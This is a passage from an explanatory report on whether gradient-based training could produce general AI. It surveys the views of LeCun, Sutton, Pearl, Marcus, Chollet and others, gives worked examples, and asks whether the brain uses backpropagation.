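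Researchers and companies also favored fields with plenty of data or with answers that a program could check. Games have scores, programs can be tested, and the internet supplies enormous amounts of text. Success in these fields is therefore weaker evidence about tasks with neither advantage, the ones Amodei is least sure about. He replies that training on checkable tasks already improves models on other tasks. How far this improvement extends is an empirical question, and it matters more than the number of fields already mastered.

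It is also unclear how much credit gradient training deserves, because its great successes came only after hardware, data and network design improved. In his own account of GPT-2, Amodei credits the breadth of the training text. None of this refutes the weak claim, which allows for new data, but the claim then depends on suitable data being available. Legg and his co-authors warn that high-quality text may run out this decade, and they are unsure whether data from simulations and AI agents can fill the gap.

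The failed predictions of limits are weaker evidence than they seem, because many sceptics were right about the systems of their day. Recurrent networks, for example, had trouble with long passages, and overcoming it took a new design, the transformer, rather than just larger networks. A record of obstacles overcome by new designs supports the weak claim much better than the strong one.

Defenders of the weak claim can describe almost any advance as a new objective or a piece of surrounding software. The claim would clearly be false if the first general AI did most of its learning without gradients, but it is hard to say what else would count against it. Gwern challenged sceptics to name the task or number that would change their minds, and defenders of the weak claim should be able to do the same.

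### Prosaic AGI

The weak claim matters for AI safety research even if it is only moderately likely. In 2016 Paul Christiano, then a safety researcher working with OpenAI, introduced the term "prosaic AGI" for general AI built without discovering a fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works. He gave this a chance of more than 10%, which was enough for his argument.

Christiano's concern was alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to do what people actually want. Researchers may have to wait to study how to align general AI if it requires an unknown idea, but they can start at once if known methods are enough, because they already have the kind of system they will need to align. They would gain little by waiting, since they would not necessarily learn how to control general AI by building it from known methods. Christiano expected such a system to come from reinforcement learning,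 which can train a network to maximize a measurable quantity such as profit. Nobody knew how to use it to make a network pursue human wishes that are much harder to measure.

One objection is that too many details are still missing. Christiano replied that most alignment proposals depend only weakly on details such as the exact architecture. He added that if the most likely design has a one-in-four chance of being right, researchers could work on that design now, so learning the answer in advance could make their work at most four times as productive.

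Some researchers, especially at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected more fundamentally that nobody could align a prosaic AGI, and that safety required a much better understanding of intelligence first. Christiano considered this unproven, but thought it would be extremely important to know if it were true, because developers would then have to coordinate to avoid building such systems. He thought the best way to find out was to try to align one.

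## The views that something must be added or replaced

Most critics of scaling accept that gradient training works but think something is missing. Some would keep the method but change the objective or architecture. Others think present systems learn from the wrong source of experience. Still others want to add components, such as causal models or explicit programs, that fitting a curve to data does not provide. Few of them would abandon gradients, so their arguments count mostly against the strong claim that pretraining alone is enough.

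### LeCun's case against predicting text

The best-known critic is Yann LeCun, who trained some of the first practical image networks with backpropagation in the late 1980s and later became chief AI scientist at Meta. Fortune (2025) reported that he thought scaling up language models would not lead to human-level AI. Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026) reports that by July 2026 he thought they were a dead end. He left Meta in late 2025, and his new company, AMI Labs, has $1.03 billion to spend on an alternative (Tech Times, *Yann LeCun World Models Bet*, 2026).

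LeCun starts from the idea that an intelligent agent has to foresee the consequences of its actions. *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* (蒋, 2026) traces this idea to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that the mind carries a small model of reality and tries out actions in it before taking them. AI researchers call such a model a world model.

LeCun thinks text is a poor source for one, and often supports this with a calculation. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry roughly two million bytes a second, so the child has taken in about 10¹⁴ bytes. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's training text is about the same size, at 33 trillion tokens of about three bytes each, and would take a person about half a million years to read. Bytes are a crude measure, though. One moment of vision looks much like the next, and people blind from birth develop normal intelligence.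 LeCun responds to the first point that a learner needs this redundancy, because nothing can be predicted in a signal without it.

A model that learns from video by predicting every pixel has to guess details of leaves, ripples and shadows that nobody could predict. 雷峰网's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲* reports that LeCun, speaking at a computer vision conference in 2026, called pixel prediction the wrong problem. He had proposed the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) in 2022 as a way to avoid it.

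### How a JEPA works

A JEPA predicts a summary of what comes next. In the version for controlling robots, one training step runs as follows:

1. An encoder, which is a neural network, turns the current image into a list of numbers called an embedding, z.
2. A second network, the predictor, takes this embedding and an action and guesses the next embedding.
3. The encoder turns the next image into its actual embedding.
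4. The loss compares the guess with the actual embedding.
5. Backpropagation computes the gradient for both networks, and the optimizer updates them.

*JEPA-x* (2026) gives the loss for a recent model, LeWorldModel:

loss = |predicted embedding − actual embedding|² + β × Ω(z)

The second term is a penalty, and β sets its strength. A small example shows why the loss needs it. Suppose each image contains a ball at position p and a lamp whose brightness f flickers at random, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. An action u moves the ball by u. The encoder computes z = a × p + c × f, and the predictor guesses that the next embedding will be z + b × u. Training adjusts a, b and c. If f′ is the lamp's next brightness, then:

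- actual next embedding: a × (p + u) + c × f′
- guess minus actual: (b − a) × u + c × (f − f′)
- average squared error: (b − a)² × u² + 2c²

The error falls as c approaches zero, so the encoder learns to ignore the lamp. A model that predicts pixels cannot ignore it, because the lamp's brightness is part of its target. Its best prediction of the brightness is always 0, which leaves an average squared error of 1 however long it trains. *Vision-Predictor-Action* (2026) gives changing light and shifting backgrounds as examples of the kind of detail that a JEPA need not use capacity to represent.

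The rest of the error disappears when b = a, which means the predictor has learned how far an action moves the ball. But the error is also zero when a, b and c are all zero. The encoder then gives every image the same embedding, which is perfectly predictable but useless. *AD-E2E-JEPA* (2026) calls this representation collapse. The penalty Ω prevents it by pushing the embeddings toward a bell-shaped distribution with the same spread in every direction. In the example, z would need a variance of about 1, so the encoder could not give every image the same value.

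The encoder may still record the wrong thing. If each video has a different fixed background, an encoder that records only the background produces embeddings that vary between videos and are perfectly predictable within each one. Vlad Sobal, LeCun and colleagues found in 2022 that JEPAs fail in this way when a distracting background stays fixed.

Before it moves anything, the system plans by running several possible action sequences through the predictor and comparing each final embedding with the embedding of a goal image. Suppose a = b = 1, the ball is at 0 and the goal is at 3. The sequence (1, 1, 1) ends at 3, with a squared distance of 0 from the goal, while (1, −1, 1) ends at 1, with a squared distance of 4, so the system picks the first sequence.

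### What JEPAs have achieved

Earlier JEPAs needed many extra techniques to avoid collapse. In *LeWorldModel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) trained one from raw pixels with only the two terms above. It has 15 million parameters and trains on one graphics processor in a few hours. It plans up to 48 times faster than world models built on large pretrained networks, and its results on simple control tasks are competitive. Its prediction error was also larger for physically impossible events.

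The newest control results are in *LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026). The model learns to predict embeddings and propose actions at the same time, so it can act at once or use its predictions to choose among its proposals. On tasks that involve a lot of contact with objects, it succeeded 89.7% of the time, compared with 28.6% for earlier JEPAs. On tasks with many steps, the success rate rose from 10.9% to 46.2%.

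JEPAs have also improved at understanding video. *UniJEPA* (2026) reports that Meta's V-JEPA 2 recognized 77.3% of actions in a standard set of short clips, compared with 67.4% for its predecessor. Another model, by LeCun and colleagues at New York University, adjusts itself during planning when, for example, an object is lighter than expected (NYU CDS, *The CDS Monthly Research Feature*, 2026).

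There is some evidence that the objective is responsible. The survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) describes a study which found that predicting, rather than reconstructing images, makes a video model's internal signals useful for choosing actions. The survey also lists as a drawback that a JEPA produces no picture of the future that a person could check. Tech Times reports that studies from LeCun's own circle in May 2026 found current JEPAs brittle.

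LeCun and Randall Balestriero made a more direct comparison with language models on 29 October 2026. According to *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM* (Cadot, 2026), they say they have shown that a small model with good data models the world better than a language model 660 times its size. This would be evidence that size alone does not make a good world model, but not that the small model can do as many kinds of tasks as a language model, which no JEPA has come close to doing.

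The main reply to LeCun is that predicting tokens can also produce a world model. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. They could read the state of the board from its activations, and when they edited those activations to represent a different board, the predicted moves changed to match. In LeCun's favour, 蒋 describes a 2024 study of a model trained on turn-by-turn taxi directions in New York. The model gave good routes until it had to take a detour, so its internal map evidently did not match the city. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom 蒋 quotes, doubts that the term "world model" is precise enough to settle the matter. She says it has come to stand for whatever current AI lacks.

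Backpropagation trains a JEPA's predictor and encoder just as it trains a language model, so LeCun's arguments are not a case against gradient training. His programme is a version of the weak claim with a new training objective.

### Marblestone's case for many objectives

Adam Marblestone, a neuroscientist who runs the research organization Convergent Research, also thinks the objective is the neglected part. In a 2016 paper with Greg Wayne and Konrad Kording, he proposed that the brain optimizes many different loss functions, which vary between areas and change as a child grows up. Language models, by contrast, do most of their learning from one simple loss. On this view, evolution supplied signals that act as a curriculum, guiding the brain to learn the right things at the right time, but supplied little knowledge directly.

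One of the paper's examples is how infants learn to recognize hands. Nobody labels hands for a baby, and hands take many shapes. But a hand is often the thing that moves just before another object starts to move. In 2012 Shimon Ullman and colleagues gave a computer model a very simple built-in sensitivity to such events, and from this it learned two difficult concepts. It learned to find hands in ordinary video, and then used hands to learn where people were looking, since people tend to look at what they are about to grasp.

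Marblestone has since drawn on a similar theory by the researcher Steven Byrnes. It holds that older parts of the brain contain fixed reactions, such as alarm at something small that scuttles. The cortex and related areas learn to predict when those reactions will happen, and the predictions can extend to things for which no reaction evolved. For example, a person who hears "there's a spider on your back" is alarmed without seeing anything.

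The theory also suggests how such a small genome could produce such a capable brain. The human genome has three billion base pairs at two bits each, or 750 megabytes. That is far too little to list the strengths of some 10¹⁴ synapses, but plenty for a few thousand rules about what to learn.

Nobody has the list of rules, and researchers who write their own may repeat the mistake Sutton described in *The Bitter Lesson*, of building in human ideas that later hold a system back. Companies have already moved some way in Marblestone's direction, since Anthropic's thousands of reinforcement learning environments each reward something different. Marblestone would add to gradient training rather than replace it, because the 2016 paper argues that the brain may well have its own way of approximating gradients.

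### Sutskever's puzzle about generalization

Ilya Sutskever, one of the three people who built AlexNet, helped start the era of scaling. In November 2025 he told Patel that this era had lasted from 2020 to 2025 and that AI was returning to an age of research. He thinks the most basic problem is that models generalize dramatically worse than people.

Sutskever points out that, in everyday use, a model that does brilliantly on programming tests may introduce a second bug while fixing the first, then bring back the first while fixing the second. He compares the model to a student who has practised competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorized every technique. Another student practises for only 100 hours and does nearly as well, and most people would expect that student to have the better career. He also notes that a teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours.

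Earlier systems show the same gap in an extreme form. According to DeepMind's 2017 paper, the Go program AlphaGo Zero played 29 million games against itself. At two hours a game, a person playing without a break would need about 6,600 years to play that many. *The AI Race* (Sublime, 2024) notes that AlphaStar, which played the video game StarCraft II, could at first handle only the maps it had trained on, whereas even weak human players have no trouble with a new map.

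Sutskever grants that evolution gives people a head start in sight and movement, which are hundreds of millions of years old. But people also learn mathematics and programming quickly, and these are far too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. He concludes that humans have a better way of learning.

One possible addition is a value function, a running estimate of how well things are going, which lets a learner correct itself before the final result. Reinforcement learning for language models often lacks one. Sutskever suggested that emotions play this role in people. He mentioned a man who lost his emotions through brain damage and remained articulate, but took hours to choose a pair of socks. A single patient cannot settle the question, and *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* objects that the damage may also have harmed the man's thinking directly,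 and that emotion and thought are hard to separate.

Defenders of scaling reply that the comparison is unfair because pretraining has to supply what humans get from evolution as well as from childhood. They say a fairer comparison would be with in-context learning, which often needs only a few examples. Since Sutskever spoke, models have also begun to solve open problems in mathematics, which is hard to explain by memorized techniques. This narrows his claim but does not refute it, because he was asking how much practice a system needs and how reliably its skill transfers.

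Sutskever leaves open whether the fault is in the objective, the architecture, the reward or the update rule. If it were in gradient descent itself, his argument would also count against the weak claim, but he has not publicly said that it is.

### Sutton and Javed on learning from experience

Richard Sutton's essay is a standard text for people who favour scaling, yet he doubts that language models are the way to general AI. In July 2026 he left Keen Technologies and founded Oak Lab with Khurram Javed, his former student. He wrote at the time that current deep learning methods are "weak and inefficient" and need fundamentally new ideas, according to The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack* (2026). In a later conversation, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he judged language models to be roughly a quarter of intelligence.

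Sutton set out his reasons most fully in Patel's interview *Richard Sutton*. He defines intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. An agent acts, sees what happens, receives a reward, and adjusts its behaviour at every step to get more reward. A language model instead learns what a person would say in a given situation. When it is in use, it gets no feedback on whether what it said was right, and its weights do not change if the reply is unexpected. Sutton argues that it can therefore predict what people will say but not what will happen.

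Patel answered that a model can say how it expects a user to reply, and can notice its own mistakes partway through a mathematics problem and start again. Sutton responded that answering a question about the future is different from being surprised by what happens and learning from the surprise. Sutton is right that a model's weights do not change during a conversation. But in-context learning does adjust the model's behavior to new information, though only temporarily, so the difference is smaller than he suggests.

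Sutton and Javed add what they call the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is vastly more complicated than any agent or simulator, so whatever an agent knows is an approximation that it has to keep updating. They therefore think training on artificial data is "a big mistake". Their goal is an agent with a trillion parameters that learns all the time on 20 watts, about the power of a human brain. Such an agent must not lose old skills as it learns new ones, and Sutton thinks the problem of losing them can be solved.

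### Whether Sutton rejects gradients

Sutton's algorithms seem to depart less from gradient training than his language suggests. One complaint is that plain gradient descent responds to an error by adjusting the weights on every active input, including inputs that are only noise. Sutton's 1992 algorithm, IDBD, addresses this by giving each weight its own learning rate and adjusting that rate from experience.

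For example, a system might have two inputs, where the correct output always equals the first input and the second input is random noise. Both weights start at 0, and each has its own learning rate of 0.1.

| | Useful input | Noise input |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs on the first example (target 1, output 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Weights afterward | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Inputs on the second example (target 1, output 0) | 1 | −1 |
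| Direction of the second correction | up | down |
| Learning rates after the second example | 0.111 | 0.090 |

After one example, the useful input and the noise look equally good. The second example pushes the useful weight the same way as before and the noise weight the opposite way. IDBD raises a learning rate when successive corrections agree and lowers it when they conflict:

change in log(learning rate) = θ × error × input × trace of recent changes to that weight

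Here the error is 1 and the trace is 0.1 for both weights. With θ = 1, the logarithm of the learning rate rises by 0.1 for the useful input and falls by 0.1 for the noise. Over many examples, the system learns which inputs are useful. Oak Lab's NetworkIDBD extends the method to neural networks. The Next Web reports that in Oak Lab's tests, NetworkIDBD learned the real pattern where noise overwhelmed ordinary gradient descent.

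Sutton derived IDBD by applying gradient descent to the learning rates themselves, so it uses more gradient descent than the usual method. Other work on agents that learn from a stream of experience without storing it also relies on gradient descent. *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning* (2026) tests optimizers that limit the size of each update, because one surprising event could otherwise wreck the weights. These optimizers credit earlier actions using a fading memory of past gradients, each of which still has to be computed.

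The broader plan, *The Oak Architecture*, would have an agent invent its own concepts. The agent forms a feature, such as "the door is open", sets itself the task of making that feature true, learns a routine for doing so, learns what the routine leads to, and then plans with it. Each part learns continually, and each weight has its own learning rate. Sutton rejects a separate training phase followed by frozen weights. The plan does not rule out backpropagation, although he clearly hopes for something better.

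### Whether human knowledge is a bad starting point

Patel's main challenge to Sutton was that a language model could supply a good starting point, and reinforcement learning could then teach it from experience. He said that a model trained this way had already earned a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and that such a model surely has the goal of solving the problem. Sutton accepted that a proof is a real goal, but said that mathematics is mostly computation, while facts about the physical world have to be learned by acting in it. He also said that starting from human knowledge has always turned out badly because researchers get locked into that approach.

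The record of game programs, which Sublime describes, is more mixed. AlphaGo began with 30 million moves from human games. AlphaGo Zero used none and became stronger by playing only against itself, which supports Sutton's view. But StarCraft II has so many possible actions that DeepMind's engineers first trained AlphaStar on 65,000 human games. The physical world offers far more choices than StarCraft, and nobody can replay it millions of times, so starting from human knowledge may help more there.

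Patel also pointed out that people learn a lot by imitation. He cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that no one could work out alone how to hunt seals in the Arctic and prepare them safely. Sutton agreed with Henrich but called this a small addition to what humans share with other animals. If we understood a squirrel, he said, we would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence. Much of the disagreement depends on that judgement. Unlike squirrels, language models have produced many proofs, but they do not go on learning from experience after training, as squirrels do all their lives.

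Readers of *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* raised two further objections. The first is that the goals an intelligent system achieves need not be its own, since an intelligent servant is conceivable. The second is that a system can learn powerful abstractions without any reward, just by trying to reduce its prediction errors.

### Pearl's ladder of causation

Judea Pearl, who won the Turing Award for his work on probability and causation, makes an argument about logic. Deep learning, in his words, has given us machines with "truly impressive abilities but no intelligence", a line that Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *QOTD*, picked as a quote of the day. Pearl arranges questions about cause and effect on a ladder with three rungs:

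- Association: what does seeing one thing suggest about another?
- Intervention: what would happen if someone did something?
- Counterfactual: what would have happened if someone had acted differently?

A made-up example shows the difference. A hospital has 100 patients with a mild illness and 100 with a severe one. The doctors decide who gets a drug based only on severity, and give it to 20 of the mild cases and 80 of the severe ones.

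| | Recovered with the drug | Recovered without it |
|---|---|---|
| Mild cases | 18 of 20 (90%) | 64 of 80 (80%) |
| Severe cases | 40 of 80 (50%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| All patients | 58 of 100 (58%) | 70 of 100 (70%) |

*Association.* Of the patients who took the drug, 58% recovered, compared with 70% of those who did not. A system predicting who will recover is right to treat taking the drug as a sign that recovery is less likely.

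*Intervention.* If everyone took the drug, the half with mild illness would recover at 90% and the half with severe illness at 50%, or 70% overall. If nobody took it, 55% would recover. The drug helps, but patients who took it recovered less often because doctors gave it mainly to sicker people. Getting the right answer requires knowing that severity influenced the choice of treatment, which the last row of the table does not show.

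An example of a counterfactual question is whether a severely ill patient who took the drug and recovered would have recovered without it. Even a perfect experiment can't settle this. If the drug never does harm, the 30% of severe patients who recover without it are among the 50% who recover with it, so the chance that she would have recovered anyway is 30/50, or 60%. If the drug cures some people and harms others, the two groups might not overlap at all, and the chance could be as low as zero.

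Elias Bareinboim and colleagues later proved that, except in special cases, complete data from one rung do not determine the answers on the next. The result holds for every learning method, so no improvement on backpropagation could avoid this limit. A system needs either causal assumptions or a different kind of data.

Language models have both, to some extent. Their training text contains reports of experiments, and a sentence such as "in a randomized trial, the drug raised recovery by 15 points" is information about an intervention, even though the model only reads it. Pearl similarly observed in 2023 that ChatGPT's data come from people who already have causal models. Matej Zečević and colleagues replied that year that such a model may be a "causal parrot", which repeats causal facts but cannot work out new ones.

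A system can also learn about causes by acting. A report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) says that systems that passively observe text or video typically learn correlations, while robots can test causal ideas by acting. It adds that a body is sufficient for this but not strictly necessary. A software agent also intervenes when it changes one line of a program and runs it again. Reinforcement learning trains models on the results of such actions.

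Even passive training can teach a system how to experiment. Andrew Lampinen and colleagues at DeepMind showed this in 2023 by training networks to imitate an expert that did experiments and then used what it had found. When the networks were allowed to act in new situations, they ran their own experiments and used causal links that had never appeared in their training data. In 2024 Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved that any agent that copes well with a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of it. So although Pearl's ladder is a sound argument about data and assumptions, it does not show that causal reasoning needs a separate component that gradients cannot train.

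### Marcus's case for symbols

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued since the 1990s that networks lack variables, the x in a rule such as "the output is x". A rule with a variable applies to every value, including new ones. In one of his early demonstrations, he trained a network to copy binary numbers, using only examples that ended in 0. When given 1111, it output 1110. People who see the same examples usually guess that the rule is to copy the number.

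The backpropagation formula explains the failure. The gradient for a weight is the error term multiplied by the incoming signal, δⱼ × hᵢ. The input for the last digit was always 0 in training, so the gradient for each of its weights was always 0. Those weights never changed, and the network learned to keep the output for the last digit at 0, so more training on even numbers would not have helped.

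Changing the architecture helps. If the network uses the same weights for every digit, what it learns about the first three also applies to the last. Attention helps more, because induction heads can copy any token. So networks can acquire something like variables, though Marcus doubts that they do so reliably enough.

Marcus therefore favours hybrid systems, in which networks handle perception and intuition while explicit symbols handle rules and facts. In *Beyond big models*, Francesca Rossi, who led the AAAI study, described to Brodsky a simple version in which a language model proposes an answer and a symbolic program checks whether it makes logical sense. AI systems increasingly work this way, by writing and running programs, and in 2025 Marcus said this vindicated him. Defenders of scaling reply that the program is just a tool and that gradient training taught the model to use it. Both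 descriptions fit the facts. If such tools turn out to be necessary, the strong claim is wrong, but the weak claim already allows for surrounding software.

### Chollet's case for program search

François Chollet, who created the deep learning library Keras, defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. A system that has seen a million similar tasks may perform well without being intelligent in this sense. He thinks gradient descent suits perception and intuition, where small changes in the input call for small changes in the output, but is poorly suited to finding exact procedures, for which it needs far too many examples.

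His alternative is to search for a short program that fits the examples. Suppose that in the examples, [1, 3, 2] becomes [6, 4, 2] and [4, 5] becomes [10, 8]. The program "double every number, then sort from largest to smallest" fits both, and it works immediately on lists of any length. Two examples are enough because very few short programs fit them.

The search is difficult because there are so many candidate programs. With 50 basic operations, there are 50¹⁰, or about 10¹⁷, possible ten-step programs. Chollet would use a neural network to guide the search. If the network narrowed each step to three plausible operations, 59,049 programs would remain. Chollet helped found a laboratory, Ndea, to work on combining neural networks with program search.

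Language models can do much the same thing more directly. In 2024 the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had GPT-4o write thousands of programs for each of Chollet's own test puzzles and kept the ones that reproduced the examples. Models that reason at length before answering can also try an approach, reject it and try another. In both cases, a model trained by gradient descent guides the search, and its weights do not change during the search.

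Of the views described here, Chollet's is the furthest from the weak claim. He would keep gradients for intuition, but he wants the system to learn new skills through search and store them as programs it can reuse. If the first general AI learned mostly this way, the weak claim would be false.

### How many researchers share these doubts

Claims that most researchers side with the critics usually rest on the 2025 AAAI survey, in which 76% called it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI. The 475 respondents were volunteers from one association rather than a random sample of the field. About 20% were students, 67% worked mainly in universities and 19% in company research, and just over half were in North America.

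Fewer people probably answered this question, because respondents chose their topics. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on AI with a physical body. Among the reasoning group, 61.8%, or about 160 people, thought that symbolic techniques would have to make up at least half of any system with human-level reasoning. It is not clear what half of a system means here.

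The phrase "current AI approaches" is just as vague. LeCun, Sutton and Marcus could all have answered "very unlikely" for incompatible reasons, and so could someone who expects gradient training to produce general AI once it has one new objective. The answers also predate the mathematical results of 2026.

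## Whether the brain learns in a similar way, and what would follow

The human brain is the only known system with the full range of human abilities, so people on every side of the argument appeal to it. People learn so quickly that Sutskever concludes they have a better learning method than current models do. Marblestone thinks the brain may approximate gradients in its own way. *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) explains that many researchers believe the whole cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, runs one general learning algorithm, and that its areas differ mainly in the input they receive. Some people think general AI is closer if that algorithm is backpropagation. Hinton now thinks backpropagation may be better than whatever the brain uses.

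### Why a match might bring general AI nearer

*Brains and backprop*, a 2018 post on the forum LessWrong, discusses whether human-level AI needs an entirely new learning algorithm or just much better engineering of the present ones. It proposes that finding out whether the brain learns by gradient descent with backpropagation could settle the question. In 2018, brains still beat deep learning at many tasks, while using about as much energy as a laptop and learning from far fewer examples than they have connections. If they did this without backpropagation, evolution had found a remarkable algorithm that researchers lacked, but if they used backpropagation, engineers had arrived at the same solution as evolution and were on the right track.

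The post distinguishes four cases:

| Backpropagation in the brain | Meaning | What the post infers |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible | No collection of living cells could do it | Unclear |
| Possible but not plausible | Cells could do it, but evolution was unlikely to get there | Unclear |
| Plausible but not actual | Evolution could have produced it but produced something else | An ingredient is probably missing, and general AI is further off |
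| Actual | The brain does it | Probably nothing is missing, and general AI is nearer |

Wheels illustrate the second case. An animal with wheels might work well, but it is hard to see how evolution could produce a separate wheel and axle in small steps. In the first two cases, we learn little from the brain's method, because backpropagation could be worse or better than what evolution found.

The third inference depends on the post's explicit assumption that the best available solution would have evolved if evolution could plausibly have produced it. This is doubtful because evolution often produces solutions that are only good enough, and a brain also has to grow from a single cell and survive damage. If the brain uses a different algorithm, that would therefore be weak evidence that engineers need it too.

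Readers of the post raised two other objections. One pointed out that backpropagation is only an efficient way of calculating a gradient, and that a system with many parts working at once might do better with another. In the two-weight network from the start of this report, the error signals have to satisfy two equations:

- for the output: ∂E/∂y = 2
- for the hidden unit: ∂E/∂h = 3 × ∂E/∂y

Backpropagation solves the equations in order, from the output backward, and gets 6 for the hidden unit. The hidden unit could also start from a guess of 0 and repeatedly move halfway to the value the second equation requires. It would pass through 3, 4.5 and 5.25 and settle at 6. In a large network, every unit could do this at the same time. On this view, the important question is whether the brain follows a gradient, however it gets one. The post's author agreed that this was the key question but knew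 of no efficient method other than backpropagation that a brain might use.

The other objection was that built-in knowledge may matter more than the learning algorithm. Children seem to hear too few sentences to learn grammar from those alone, which suggests that evolution supplied some of it. Even if children learned by backpropagation, that would not explain the part they were born with. The reader also mentioned capsule networks, which Hinton designed to represent objects in three dimensions. They use backpropagation, as ordinary image networks do, so any advantage would have to come from their architecture.

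Language models have since learned grammar with none built in, and Hinton treats this as a refutation of the linguist Noam Chomsky, who held that grammar is largely innate (Mounk, in *Geoffrey Hinton on Artificial Intelligence*). But the models are trained on vastly more text than any child hears, so their success doesn't explain how children learn grammar from so little, and the objection still stands. Finding backpropagation in the brain would show that engineers had the right way to compute gradients, but their architecture, objective or data might still be wrong.

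### Hinton's changes of mind

Hinton has held several views on this question. The 1986 paper that made backpropagation famous, which he co-wrote, called it implausible as a model of the brain. According to *Brains and backprop*, he gave up on the idea that the brain uses backpropagation for a decade because the cortex lacks suitable return connections, until a surprising result in 2016 revived it. In 2017 he was doubtful about the algorithm even for machines and advised people to "throw it all away and start again", as quoted in Slashdot's *Artificial Intelligence Pioneer Says We Need To Start Over* (2017). Three years later he co-wrote a paper arguing that the brain may approximate backpropagation after all.

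In 2023 Hinton changed his mind about which method is better. *The ‘godfather of AI’ says he’s scared tech will get smarter* (Hamilton, 2023) reports his reasoning. The brain has about 100 trillion connections. Hinton put the number in the technology behind ChatGPT at between 500 billion and a trillion, yet thought GPT-4 knew hundreds of times more than any one person. He suggested it might have a "much better learning algorithm" than people do.

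His second argument is that digital models can be copied. The same model can run on many machines, which makes it "immortal" in the words of Hinton (2023), *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* Brains are analog, and each one learns to exploit the peculiarities of its own cells, so one person's connection strengths would be useless in another person's brain. Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023) explains that a brain's knowledge dies with it unless someone has passed it on by teaching, which is slow, while identical digital models can each study different data and then average their weight changes.

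Speech is far slower than sharing weight changes directly. Christophe Coupé and colleagues estimated in 2019 that speech conveys about 39 bits a second. At that rate, a trillion weight changes of 16 bits each, or 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, would take about 13,000 years to say aloud. Much of that information would be redundant, but not plausibly enough to close the gap.

However, copying is an advantage of digital hardware and would help any algorithm that changes weights in identical copies. Only the comparison of connections concerns backpropagation itself. Hinton connects the two by noting that backpropagation, which digital computers can run, scales much better than any procedure yet found for analog hardware.

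Hinton's position fits the post's first two cases, in which evolution could not easily have reached backpropagation. It is also closer to the first reader's objection than it looks. After winning the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, he told Mounk that the brain probably does get a gradient, though perhaps by a method other than backpropagation, and that no theory of how it does so works really well. Analytics India Magazine reports that he no longer believes making networks more like brains would improve them.

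### Testing the comparison against the data

A language model holds more knowledge in a trillion connections than a brain does in 100 trillion. That may be because backpropagation is a better algorithm, but the model also had far more to learn from, as Hinton acknowledges. He told Mounk that a person lives for only about two billion seconds, so the brain has plenty of connections and little experience. A language model has trillions of examples and comparatively few connections. Backpropagation is very good at packing a lot of information into few connections, and the brain may have a different algorithm because it faces the opposite problem.

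A rough calculation shows how much the data matter. Someone who hears or reads 30,000 words a day for 60 years takes in about 660 million words. DeepSeek-V4-Pro trained on 33 trillion tokens, or very roughly 25 trillion words, which is about 38,000 times as many. Suppose a model of this kind knows 1,000 times as much as a person and has a hundredth as many connections. Then:

- knowledge per connection: 1,000 × 100 = 100,000 times the person's
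- knowledge per word read or heard: 1,000 / 38,000, or about a fortieth of the person's

The model looks far better on one measure but far worse on the other. The thousandfold figure is only an impression. Hinton said "hundreds of times" in Hamilton's account, a thousand times according to MIT Sloan, and thousands of times in the abstract of the University of Toronto's *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*

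People also learn from more than words. At the rate LeCun uses for the optic nerves, a 60-year-old has received about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes, about 25 times the size of the model's training text, although most of this visual data was repetitive. And many of the brain's connections store things that a quiz wouldn't measure, such as how to walk on ice or recognize a face from the side.

The comparison is good evidence that gradient training can store a great deal of text in a network, but it doesn't show that backpropagation is the better learning algorithm in general, and is poor support for that claim, because nobody has given both learners the same data. Whether backpropagation is better matters for general AI wherever data are scarce. Hinton responds that a system that can reason can produce its own training data, as Go programs do when they play against themselves. He thinks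 the same approach suits mathematics, which he calls a kind of closed world.

### What neurons seem unable to do

Whether the brain could run backpropagation depends on how its cells communicate and learn. Neurons mostly communicate with brief electrical pulses called spikes, which travel in one direction along a fibre and cross to other cells at connections called synapses. Learning changes the strength of these synapses. For decades the leading explanation was a rule Donald Hebb proposed in 1949, often paraphrased as "neurons that fire together, wire together" (Quanta Magazine (2021)). Hebb's rule uses only information available at the synapse, but it strengthens a connection between two active cells even when the result is a mistake.

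Backpropagation corrects mistakes, but it seems to require things that neurons lack. Francis Crick, who helped discover the structure of DNA, was among those who made this case in 1989. The main objections are:

- *Matching return connections.* The backward pass multiplies each error by the weight that the signal used on the way forward. A brain would need a second set of connections running the other way with exactly the same strengths. *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) notes that two-way connections are more common in the cortex than chance would predict, but they are often missing, and where they exist the two strengths do not match precisely, or even always agree in sign.
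- *Separate phases.* The network first computes its output and stores every activity, then sends errors back. Brains have no obvious way to pause while they do this.
- *Signed errors.* An error can be positive or negative, but a neuron cannot fire fewer than zero times a second. It also has to represent what it has detected, which seems to leave it no means of representing an error as well.
- *Spikes.* Backpropagation uses smoothly varying numbers, and a spike either happens or does not.

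These objections all arise because the correct change to a synapse depends on everything between it and the final result, while evidence from the cortex suggests that a synapse responds only to the two cells it joins and perhaps to a chemical signal that spreads to many cells at once. The lack of a teacher is no more of an obstacle for brains than for language models, because the input can supply the targets. For instance, someone who reads "She scromed him with the frying pan" can infer from the context that the invented verb describes something unpleasant.

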